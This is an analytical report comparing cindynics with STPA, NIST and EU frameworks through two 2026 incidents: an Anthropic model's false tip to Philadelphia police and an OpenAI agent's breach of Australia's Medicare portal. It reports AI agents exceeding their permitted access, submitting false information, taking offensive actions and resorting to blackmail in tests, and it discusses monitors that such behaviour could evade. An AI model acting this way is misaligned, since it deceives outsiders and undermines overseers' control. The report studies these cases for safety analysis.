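The blank is deliberate, because people readily fill it from the tone of an incident and reach different answers. The summary above Rosenberg's (2026) report for *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, said that the model "posed as" someone with knowledge of the case, which suggests an intention to deceive. Anthropic wrote that the model appeared only to have been producing example content, without trying to mislead anyone in pursuit of a goal. The words on the form are consistent with both readings, and there are motives for preferring either one, since Anthropic built the model and the sinister reading makes a better story.

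Anthropic's researchers also use the language of motives. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blamed the earlier break-ins on poor operational security and on two problems in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described agentic misalignment, in which an agent works against its users, as a model pursuing "its own motivation". Such phrases can summarise behaviour usefully, but they mislead when an analyst copies them into the goals row as though someone had observed the motive directly.

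Test scores are no safer as a basis for inferring a model's values. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's test for agentic misalignment, according to The Jerusalem Post, whereas the older Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of some scenarios. An analyst relying on the newer score might have written "honest" in the grid, and would then have had to explain the tip. The score describes how the model behaved in the test scenarios, and filling in a form on a random web page was a different situation.

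An experiment is a better way to fill the models row, and Anthropic ran one on the break-ins. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. To test whether the models acted as they did because they were misled, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so a mistaken picture of the situation cannot be the whole explanation.

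An analyst could do the same with the tip by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 an offline copy of the police page and running the test many times, with and without a sentence stating that detectives read every submission. If the sentence made false tips much rarer, the analyst could record that the model's behaviour depends on whether the text mentions a real reader. If it made no difference, better instructions would probably not be enough.

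On balance, an analyst comparing grids should count the model as an actor, provided that every entry comes from instructions, transcripts or repeated tests. The analyst should never list the model in the column for who can settle a dissonance. Anthropic chose the task, wrote the prohibitions and connected the test to the internet, so writing "the model" in that column would dilute responsibility in the analysis itself.

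### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public material. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the source for this chronology, draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released on 23 November. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

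The four actors, which correspond roughly to those in Philadelphia, are the OpenAI staff who ran and reviewed the agent, the company's leadership, the Australian government as operator, and the public. Treating the government as one actor is crude, because Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, knew about the breach well before the prime minister's office did.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia at an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later during a daily sweep. The agency's cybersecurity team confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after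 the email.

*Failure to communicate* is therefore "shown" on both sides. OpenAI held the information for at least 29 days, then sent it to an address meant for strangers. *No learning from experience* is also shown, in the limited sense used for Anthropic, because OpenAI had a record of the breach but took up to 54 days to find it. The lack of a procedure for finding dangers in advance is suggested, because the agent had an open-ended task, internet access and reduced safeguards. Poor crisis preparation is also suggested, since the messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. There is too little evidence to mark any of the other six deficits. In particular, running an agent without its usual safeguards does not prove that OpenAI put production first, because researchers may do so to find out what the agent can do.

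Unlike the deficits, the grids show that the people involved understood the incident differently. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia's technical staff treated it as one, testing and repairing the portal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saw it as a foreign company's agent hacking Australia's public health insurance system. The email mentioned that a model had reached files on the server, so it supported both descriptions. But a vulnerability report goes to technicians, while an intrusion by a foreign company would go to ministers. The label probably delayed the response by several days, although OpenAI could have avoided the problem by ringing a senior official.

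The dispute over delay also recurred. Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Yet he also considered the direct effects minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The dissonance is clearer here than in Philadelphia because one person held both that the incident did little harm and that it was unacceptable. An AI company therefore does not answer such a complaint by repeating that the impact was small.

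The table should also include his government's own nine days. The public learned of the breach only when the government announced it. The first reports, including Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), appeared on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email.

The agent's grid would contain its assigned goal of researching medical spending and the record of its failed and successful attempts. "Persistence" in Anthropic's sense describes this agent's behaviour much better than it describes the false tip, but it covers only what the agent did after a failure. It doesn't establish that the agent was determined to get the data, or whether it would have stopped if its instructions had limited it to published data.

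### Findings that recur

| Interval | False tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| From the action to its discovery | 72 days | Up to 54 days |
| From the discovery to telling the operator | 9 days | At least 29 days |
| From telling the operator to publication | 2 days | 14 days |
| Whole period | 83 days | 97 days |

The operators waited almost equally long, 81 days in Philadelphia and 83 in Australia, but for different reasons. Nearly all of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew about the incident, while at least a third of the delay in Australia came after OpenAI knew. A regulator who required companies to report incidents promptly after finding them would therefore have helped a good deal in Australia but very little in Philadelphia.

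Both companies detected the incident late, by going back through old records. Neither seems to have agreed in advance with the site's operator on whom to tell or how quickly. Both had run a model on the live internet with a task broad enough to take it to places nobody had planned for. In both cases, officials objected to the delay even though the known damage was small.

Two cases can't show that these weaknesses are common, let alone that they cause incidents. Both incidents became known because a company searched its records and reported what it found. The comparison leaves out incidents that companies never found or kept quiet about, so delays at less careful companies may be longer.

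### What the analysis recommends

The table compares the recommended actions with the steps the companies and agencies had already taken. The accounts of the Medicare breach deal mostly with what OpenAI told the government, so they give less detail about OpenAI's testing than Anthropic gave about its own testing.

| Recommended action | Finding it answers | Steps already taken |
|---|---|---|
| Test on offline copies of websites, and use live sites only when a copy will not do | Broad tasks on the live internet | Anthropic suspended live access for all internal evaluations and moved some public tests offline or stopped them |
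| Block submissions to other people's forms unless the operator has agreed | Prohibitions that left out forms | Anthropic built tools that blocked every case it had described |
| Test how models apply broad prohibitions to unfamiliar pages | Dissonance between staff and model over "destructive" | Anthropic was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely |
| Set a time limit for reviewing the transcripts of any test with internet access | Late detection | Both companies searched old runs, and Anthropic was extending its search |
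| Agree on a named contact and a deadline for telling operators | Dissonance over delay | Anthropic notified each agency, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia and offered a briefing |
| Let outsiders check how often incidents occur | The public's lack of data | Anthropic arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the break-ins |
| Review spam filters and inboxes for incident reports | Weaknesses on the operators' side | Services Australia was repairing its portal by 14 September |

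Some of these steps address the findings only in part. By 31 August, Anthropic had a monitor that could block an action in real time and alert a human. It watched for models that aggressively probed or escaped a test environment, or that unexpectedly gained access to the internet. Claude Haiku 4.5 had done none of these things on the police site, where its access was intentional, so that monitor would probably have missed the tip. The later tools did block it, but even if they catch every known case, they may miss a new one.

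Outside verification is incomplete for a similar reason. The plan for METR concerned the break-ins. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the October disclosure but said it underlined the need for credible third-party checks. Anthropic could meet much of that need by giving a reviewer the total number of runs with internet access and a random sample of the transcripts.

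Suspending live access is the strongest measure, and the axiom of ago-antagonism applies to it. A copied website is safe because it has no detectives behind it, but a model may behave differently on a copy than on the real web. If Anthropic tests only on copies, its customers may be the first to discover what a model does on a live site. The company intends to suspend access only until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A cautious next step would be to restore access first on sites whose operators have agreed to take part and know whom to call.

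## What the deficit list adds to existing AI safety frameworks

A safety engineer with no knowledge of cindynics could have recommended most of the same steps after the false tip in Philadelphia. The engineer would probably have used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding unsafe actions and missing feedback between the controllers of a system. A compliance officer might have started from the US government's AI Risk Management Framework or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three already cover organisational failings. The ten systemic deficits are therefore worth an analyst's time only if they help identify problems that these frameworks miss or that their users tend to forget.

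### How STPA works

Some accidents happen even though every part works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars could not drive off the ferries in Washington State. The rental company had fitted a security device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

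STPA has four steps. Thomas (2024) teaches the reasoning behind them with a spacecraft that switched off its engines in mid-air, which is also how Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander:

1. *Losses and hazards.* The analyst asks the stakeholders what they cannot accept losing, in this case the spacecraft and its mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as falling towards the ground without power. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: the engines must run until the lander has touched down.
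2. *Control structure.* The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The computer commands the engines, and sensors on the landing legs send it feedback. The controller's representation of the situation, based on this feedback, is its process model.
3. *Unsafe control actions.* A controller can fail to give a command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. On the lander, the unsafe action was shutting down the engines in the air.
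4. *Causal scenarios.* The analyst works backwards to explain each unsafe action. As the legs unfolded, their sensors gave false signals. Engineers knew this happened but had not put it in the software requirements, so the computer registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up.

Analysts find the last step difficult. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

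"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in STPA than "danger" has in cindynics. The deep end of a swimming pool is a danger but not an STPA hazard, because a hazard has to be a state that the operators never want. An unwatched child in the deep end would be a hazard. The difference matters because an engineer can write a requirement that no child be left unwatched there, but can't write one that rules out deep water.

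### What STPA studies of AI have found

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed recent study. They examined a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software, and asked how staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or halt its changes in time. They had no access to a real company, so they built a description of a generic one from published safety frameworks, reports on models, and laws, and analysed it with STPA and two related methods.

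One of these, STECA, is a way to find gaps in a written plan of who should control what. It produced about 50 findings. Companies had described technical controls such as restricted test environments in some detail, but had named no owner for four tasks: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. The documents also named someone who could widen a deployment but nobody who could narrow it.

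Using STPA itself, the team found ways an order to stop the agent could come too late. A manager might recognise the danger but have to wait for a decision procedure, or the warning might sit in a queue. The third method, FRAM, traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. Over months, staff may grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and give the same reviewers more code to check. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.

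That last finding resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, which the ten deficits leave out. Cindynics calls the lack of owners diluted responsibility, and Carlucci and colleagues identified this problem without using the deficit list. However, they worked only from documents and acknowledge that real companies may have these owners. They also note that different analysts would probably draw different control structures from the same sources, so their findings are possible problems for a company to check.

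Other studies extend the method more than they test it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) turn it into a set of prompts about AI for each part of a control loop and demonstrate them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. *E-LENS* (2025) applies STPA to ethics by counting unfairness as a loss. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software with machine-learning components and repeats the analysis whenever engineers add a safeguard.

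Barrett and colleagues list systems with no single controller among the cases they have not fully addressed. This gap matters when comparing STPA with cindynics. Neither operator of the Mont Blanc tunnel controlled the other, and no AI company controls the police. STPA works best where somebody is in charge, though an analyst can still draw two controllers side by side and look for missing coordination.

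### The case that system safety already covers organisations

STPA belongs to the wider field of system safety, whose defenders would say that it has always covered more than equipment. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) quotes a definition by Nancy Leveson that includes political processes, managers' attitudes, the effects of the law on accident investigations, and public opinion. Dobbe uses it to criticise the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, in which 96 experts recognised the need for system safety but concentrated on technical remedies and left that need out of the executive summary. Dobbe's earlier *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from Leveson's work, one of which is that blame is the enemy of safety.

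The handbook also explains how to study an organisation. Leveson's team interviews staff about what goes wrong, works out which values the organisation would need, turns these into requirements, and looks for the person responsible for meeting each one. In the worked example, project managers earn more for keeping to schedule and budget than for quality and safety. A cindynic analyst would record this as putting production before safety. Leveson's procedure also identifies whose pay to change.

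A later chapter describes the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. Its programme managers may choose only options that an independent technical authority has found acceptable, and a separate body with equal power checks that they comply. Auditors examine even the top admirals. Under a similar arrangement, Anthropic's chief executive would not be able to reverse on his own the training delay he announced in November 2026.

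Leveson also objects to general lists of accident warning signs, and her objection applies directly to the ten deficits. She writes that researchers have proposed such signs, usually five or six, with little data on how well they work. These lists cover what many organisations share and may miss what matters most in a particular one. She recommends that analysts record the assumptions behind an organisation's own safety measures and check whether they still hold. For example, if a company assumes that its staff read transcripts within a week, analysts can check when the transcripts were read.

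This is a strong case for system safety as a body of knowledge, but a weaker one for what analysts do in practice. The advice on culture is not part of STPA's four steps, so a team can finish a study without using it. Carlucci and colleagues gave their generic company three controllers: a safety office, a software engineer and the agent. Nobody in their diagram has to choose between a launch date and a safety test, although their discussion of gradual drift mentions pressure for productivity. Leveson's approach also depends on somebody having recorded the assumptions, whereas an auditor can use a general list on a company that has written nothing down.

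AI researchers have known of these organisational questions since at least 2023, so cindynics adds nothing new by showing that organisations matter to AI safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists organisational risks as one of four categories, alongside malicious use, an AI race and rogue AIs. It discusses the Challenger and Chernobyl accidents and recommends a stronger safety culture.

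### What NIST and the EU ask of organisations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST groups its recommendations under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Most of the advice on responsibility and culture is under Govern.

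Organisations that follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework document who is responsible for AI risks and how those people communicate (Govern 2.1). Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3). Policies should encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" (Govern 4.1). Staff track incidents and tell the people affected (Manage 4.3), but NIST sets no deadline for doing so. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but the passages cited here don't concern those subjects.

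Companies can sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories make ten commitments, and Commitment 8 is one of the two most relevant to this comparison. It requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking serious risks, and to promote a "healthy risk culture", in which leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.

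Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious incidents to the authorities. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, for example to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

That starting point limits what the deadlines could have done in the two incidents of 2026. If the five-day limit had covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. However, the report would have gone to European officials. The Philadelphia tip probably wouldn't have counted as a serious incident. Deadlines of this kind also don't cover the weeks before a company finds a serious incident.

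### The ten deficits against the three frameworks

In the table below, "explicit" means that a passage names the failing or recommends a specific practice against it. "Partial" means that a passage addresses it only in general terms or leaves out an important part. "Absent" would mean that no passage addresses it. The STPA column includes the handbook's advice on managing organisations. A deficit is "new" if it is marked "absent" in all three columns, "redundant" if it is marked "explicit" in all three, and otherwise "a useful reminder". These markings are original to this report, and another reader could reasonably change some of them.

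| Deficit | STPA | NIST framework 1.0 | EU Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in infallibility | Explicit: a "culture of denial" dismisses credible warnings (ch. 7) | Partial: critical thinking (Govern 4.1) | Explicit: state when the case for a model's safety would no longer hold (Commitment 7) | Useful reminder |
| Oversimplification | Explicit: do not ignore factors that yield no number (ch. 7) | Explicit: document risks that nobody can measure (Measure 1.1) | Partial: several kinds of evidence, but capability alone may define the risk levels (Commitments 3 and 4) | Useful reminder |
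| Self-centredness | Partial: a warning against arrogance, but reporting channels mainly for staff (ch. 7) | Explicit: collect and consider outside feedback (Govern 5.1) | Explicit: independent evaluators, with exceptions (Appendix 3) | Useful reminder |
| Failure to communicate | Explicit: direct links between safety staff and decision-makers (ch. 7) | Explicit: clear lines of communication (Govern 2.1) | Explicit: staff can challenge decisions (Measure 8.3) | Redundant |
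| Production before safety | Explicit: technical decisions independent of the schedule (ch. 5) | Partial: "safety-first mindset", but nothing on deadlines or pay (Govern 4.1) | Explicit: incentives against excessive risk (Measure 8.3) | Useful reminder |
| Diluted responsibility | Explicit: "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is" (ch. 7) | Explicit: documented roles, accountable executives (Govern 2.1 and 2.3) | Explicit: defined responsibilities at each level (Measure 8.1) | Redundant |
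| No learning from experience | Explicit: investigate incidents and check that the fixes worked (ch. 7) | Explicit: track and respond to incidents (Manage 4.3) | Explicit: analyse the causes of serious incidents (Commitment 9) | Redundant |
| No cindynic procedure, read as no procedure for finding dangers | Explicit: the four steps (ch. 2) | Explicit: the Map function | Explicit: a process for identifying risks (Commitment 2) | Redundant |
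| Insufficient knowledge | Explicit: audit what staff actually know (ch. 7) | Explicit: training (Govern 2.2) | Explicit: qualified evaluation teams (Appendix 3) | Redundant |
| No crisis preparation | Explicit: action plans with triggers (ch. 6) | Explicit: the means and responsibility for shutting systems down (Manage 2.4) | Partial: someone manages the response, but no rehearsed plan (Measure 8.1) | Useful reminder |

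None of the ten deficits is new, and five are redundant. The other five are useful to different people. Someone working from the NIST framework could easily complete every item without asking what managers earn for an early launch, so the "production before safety" deficit is a valuable prompt there. An STPA analyst would benefit more from checking for self-centredness, because a control diagram may show no channel for warnings from outsiders. Checking for oversimplification is useful when applying the EU Code, because a model can be more dangerous than its score on one measure suggests, a point raised in the dispute over perplexity.

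Three of the five reminders are among the four cultural deficits. Written frameworks are likely to be weakest here, because an organisation can document a role or a reporting deadline more easily than a willingness to be wrong. But the list gives an auditor no better way to detect these deficits than Leveson's interviews do.

A deficit that existing frameworks already cover can still be common. All three frameworks explicitly include "no learning from experience", yet it was one of the few deficits that the public record established at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had plenty of published advice on the subject. A one-page list may help a manager who would not look through the handbook's chapters, but a short checklist based on Leveson's work could help just as much.

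### One control loop in Philadelphia

Applying STPA to the incident gives a more direct comparison. An analyst would begin with a loss, such as detectives wasting time on a false lead or a victim's family suffering further distress. The hazard is that a model under test submits false information to a real organisation. In the simplest control loop, Anthropic's evaluation staff control the model through its instructions and web access, and get feedback from each test's transcript.

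The table lists the four ways one control action, giving the model live access to the web, can be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Application to live web access |
|---|---|
| Not provided | No hazard, because the model cannot reach anyone outside |
| Provided | Staff let the model submit forms to organisations that have not agreed to a test |
| At the wrong time | Staff give access before anyone has checked where randomly chosen pages might lead |
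| Applied for too long | Staff leave access on after the model has opened a police tip form |

The analyst then looks for causes. The staff may have believed that their prohibitions made live sites safe, which would be an error in their process model. The transcript recorded what the model did, but this feedback did not reach anyone who could act on it until September. The staff also may not have known how the model would interpret the word "destructive".

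The analyst derives two constraints from the hazard. A model must not submit a form to an outside organisation that has not agreed to the test. If it does, staff must find out and tell the organisation before anyone acts on the submission.

These results overlap heavily with the cindynic ones. Both methods identify the unrestricted forms, the late detection and the need to deal with site operators in advance. But STPA makes the timing clearer. The model could fill in and send the form within a single test, so reviewing the transcript afterwards could not have prevented the tip. The cindynic proposal to set a time limit for transcript review would only have shortened the aftermath. To prevent the tip, Anthropic needed a barrier that worked before submission, like the tools it has since built.

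Carlucci and colleagues identified this kind of weakness in June 2026, a month before the tip. They noted that Anthropic and OpenAI both said their monitoring of agents took place after a session had ended.

STPA also doesn't require the analyst to decide whether a model is equipment or an actor. A model controls a web browser and is controlled by staff, so the diagram shows it in both roles. The analyst has to describe what information the model receives and how it selects actions, but STPA has no values row that could be left blank.

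The cindynic study found two things missing from this loop. One is the police department's spam filter, which may discard genuine anonymous tips. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing a system's boundary around the parts its designers can at least partly control, and Anthropic has no control over a police inbox. The other is the disagreement between Anthropic and the police about whether an incident with almost no effect can be serious. An STPA analyst could have learned the police's view in the first step by asking them which losses they could not accept. But their answer would have gone into a common list of losses, which need not show who considered each loss unacceptable.

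Another analyst could have included the police in the control structure from the start, so the difference comes as much from analysts' habits as from the method. Still, a company that commissions an STPA study of its own tests will probably follow the handbook's advice and leave the police out.

### Classifying risks and describing actors

Many AI frameworks begin with neither a control structure nor a list of actors, but with the type of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts risks along seven dimensions:

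- intent: whether someone means to cause harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted;
- entity: whether the risk comes from people, an AI or both;
- polarity: whether one agent or several are involved;
- linearity: whether causes follow one another simply or interact;
- reach: whether the harm spreads to outsiders;
- order: whether the harm is direct or a consequence of earlier effects.

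Chin's dimensions describe a risk, while the five dimensions of cindynics (data, models, goals, rules and values) describe somebody who may contribute to it. Chin also attaches countermeasures to each type of risk. Those for deliberate misuse include checking who the customers are, and those for risks with interacting causes include STPA.

This classification makes the false tip and the Medicare breach look alike. In both, as far as anyone knows, nobody intended harm, the immediate source was a single AI agent, and the effects reached outsiders. They may differ in competency, since the Medicare agent succeeded in getting data it should not have had, while the false tip looks more like a failure. Grouping incidents this way could help a regulator choose measures for a whole class of them. But the seven dimensions don't record that Anthropic was slow to find the problem while OpenAI was slow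 to report it, because those are facts about the companies.

Classification also requires more judgement than it seems to. Chin labels the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved. But Chin also lists mass injury and loss of life as the consequence, which is hard to reconcile with that label.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a related weakness in safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers keep working on the case throughout the system's life. The paper argues that AI developers focus their safety cases on what a model can do when it is ready for release, and give too little attention to decisions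 made during training or after release.

Feakins and colleagues also question how developers choose their hazards. One influential proposal counts a harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether giving an AI system the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches such a threshold, and who decides. The false tip and the Medicare breach both fell far below that threshold, but they exposed weaknesses that could matter in a worse incident. An analyst who starts from the actors can study these small cases without first arguing that they could have been catastrophes.

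The same critique notes a suggestion in the literature that arguments about organisational and training culture apply only to less capable systems, presumably on the grounds that good habits cannot contain a very powerful model. Feakins and colleagues argue the opposite, that a more capable and opaque system depends more on a safe organisation around it. They have the better argument, because any technical safeguard still needs someone to maintain it and act on its warnings. But their example safety case also begins with hazards, namely deception by a model and its ability to help with weapons. This is sensible when developers need to show that they have considered particular harms.

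### What cindynics lacks

A study that begins with actors can overlook the harm they might cause. An analyst could complete five-dimension grids for everyone at an AI company without asking whether the company's model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Companies that sign the EU Code must assess that risk, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but the ten deficits include no comparable list of outcomes.

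Cindynics also has no equivalent of STPA's chain from cause to requirement. Each STPA scenario explains an unsafe action, which leads to a hazard, which leads to a loss. An engineer who wants to remove a safeguard can follow the chain to see what the safeguard protects. A cindynic table may record that responsibility is diluted, but it does not specify which action would then go wrong, how quickly someone would have to respond, or what would count as a repair.

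Cindynics is also weak on change. Its analysts make a new description after a serious incident, while Leveson wants organisations to assess changes before they cause one. In her method, each recorded assumption comes with a way to check it, a time for the check and an action to take if the assumption fails. For example, the designers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system assumed that traffic would reach at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles over the next 20 years, so denser traffic should prompt a review. An AI company could likewise treat a new model as a reason to review its assumptions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that replacing a model can make its monitors out of date immediately, because staff adjusted them to the old one.

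Other methods also have trouble setting priorities. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because they had no operational data on how often things go wrong or how badly. An STPA analyst can at least sort findings by the losses they lead to, once stakeholders have said which losses are worst.

The ten deficits are therefore most promising as a second pass over an STPA control structure. The analyst could put the five useful reminders to each controller in turn, and to at least one outsider who might receive the model's output. In the Philadelphia case, the analyst would have asked the evaluation staff whose warnings they would not hear, and asked the police what they do with a tip with no name on it.

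## What the dissonance table adds to the study of disagreement about AI

STPA has no equivalent of the dissonance table. But social scientists have sorted disagreements for decades, and one team has used language models to help sort disagreements about AI. The table is worth an analyst's time if it reveals something that team's method leaves out.

### Where arguments about AI risk part ways

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American long-form interview series, said about AI. The September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and three debates: whether AI threatens human existence, how it will affect employment, and how it will affect human relationships.

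The researchers treat an opinion as the end of a chain of premises, which they sort into five types:

- *factual*: something is or was the case;
- *forecast*: something will happen;
- *causal*: one thing brings about or prevents another;
- *evaluative*: something is good or bad;
- *definitional*: a term has a certain meaning or scope.

Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, do each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares their results with the source and makes the final decision. They summarise each guest's views and extract the chains, including premises that the guest left unsaid but the argument needs. The researchers then pair every optimistic chain in a debate with every pessimistic one, and the models apply three tests:

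1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair does not disagree.
2. Which premises contradict each other, and of what type are they?
3. If the speakers settled one contradiction, would another disappear? A contradiction that depends on no other is a "root".

Many opposing speakers did not contradict each other. The models found a real disagreement in 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37 per cent on employment and 26 per cent on relationships.

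One of the real disagreements is between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks developers can manage catastrophic risks as AI improves step by step, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They disagree on seven points, four of which depend on a fifth, whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two underlying disagreements are whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

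A common type of premise will often appear in contradictions simply because it is common. The table therefore gives each type's average share of the root contradictions, followed in brackets by its share of all premises in the paired chains.

| Type of premise | Existential risk (7,477 pairs) | Employment (833 pairs) | Relationships (255 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
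| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%), counting all contradictions |

Speakers disagreed about causes more often than the number of causal premises would suggest, and about facts much less often than the number of factual premises would suggest. Values were a minor source of disagreement except in the debate on relationships, where some guests doubted that an artificial companion could count as a real one. Even there, values may have exceeded their expected share by chance, because the debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

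Truong and colleagues respond to the objection that people leave their values unsaid. They say that their method recovers unspoken premises, and that 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises it found were implicit. They also cite an experiment in which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others had experts with opposing views work together for months. Those experts' disagreements were also about causes and forecasts, although they had plenty of time to express their values.

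A problem with the instrument worries me less than it might worry a critic of the whole approach, but it deserves attention.

An earlier study by Koçak and others found that language models diagnose conflicts nearly as well as people do, but attribute too many of them to beliefs about causes. The new results also lean toward causal beliefs. Two doctoral students checked the extracted chains and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but the paper mainly reports how often the models agreed with one another when sorting contradictions. The causal shares may therefore be too high, though this bias would not explain why forecasts dominate the employment debate.

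### What the five dimensions catch

No cindynicist seems to have compared these premises with the five dimensions. The closest match is probably this:

| Type of premise | Nearest dimension | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Data | Close |
| Causal | Models | Close |
| Forecast | Models | Fair, since people use models to make forecasts |
| Evaluative | Values | Fair |
| Definitional | None | Terms can be unclear on any dimension |
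| None | Goals | Left over |
| None | Rules | Left over |

On this mapping, the models row would hold about 66 per cent of the root contradictions on existential risk and 86 per cent of those on employment, so the grid is coarsest where the speakers disagree most. An analyst studying arguments about AI should split the row into forecasts and claims about causes, because disputes about them call for different remedies. People can revise a forecast as evidence comes in, but a dispute about causes may need research designed to test it.

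The grid is more useful for analysing goals. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research in which speakers did not state their goals because they regarded them as good in themselves. In the employment debate, OpenAI's Sam Altman argues that AI will lead to a richer society and that the transition is no cause for concern. An analyst filling in the grid would also record that his company sells AI. Knowing this helps to predict what he will do if the evidence contradicts his argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

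Rules are also hard to express as premises. A lawyer can believe that a law exempts AI testing and also that it shouldn't, so an obligation differs from a judgement about what is good. People inside organisations often argue about who must report an incident to whom, but podcast guests have little reason to discuss it. Part of the grid's advantage therefore comes from the material it was made for. A researcher could add goals and rules to the list of premises without adopting the rest of cindynics.

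### What surveys show about insiders and the public

Anthropic has compared its own staff's expectations about AI with those of the American public. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The results below come from that summary and the original report, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026).

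| Belief or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28%, among workers | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

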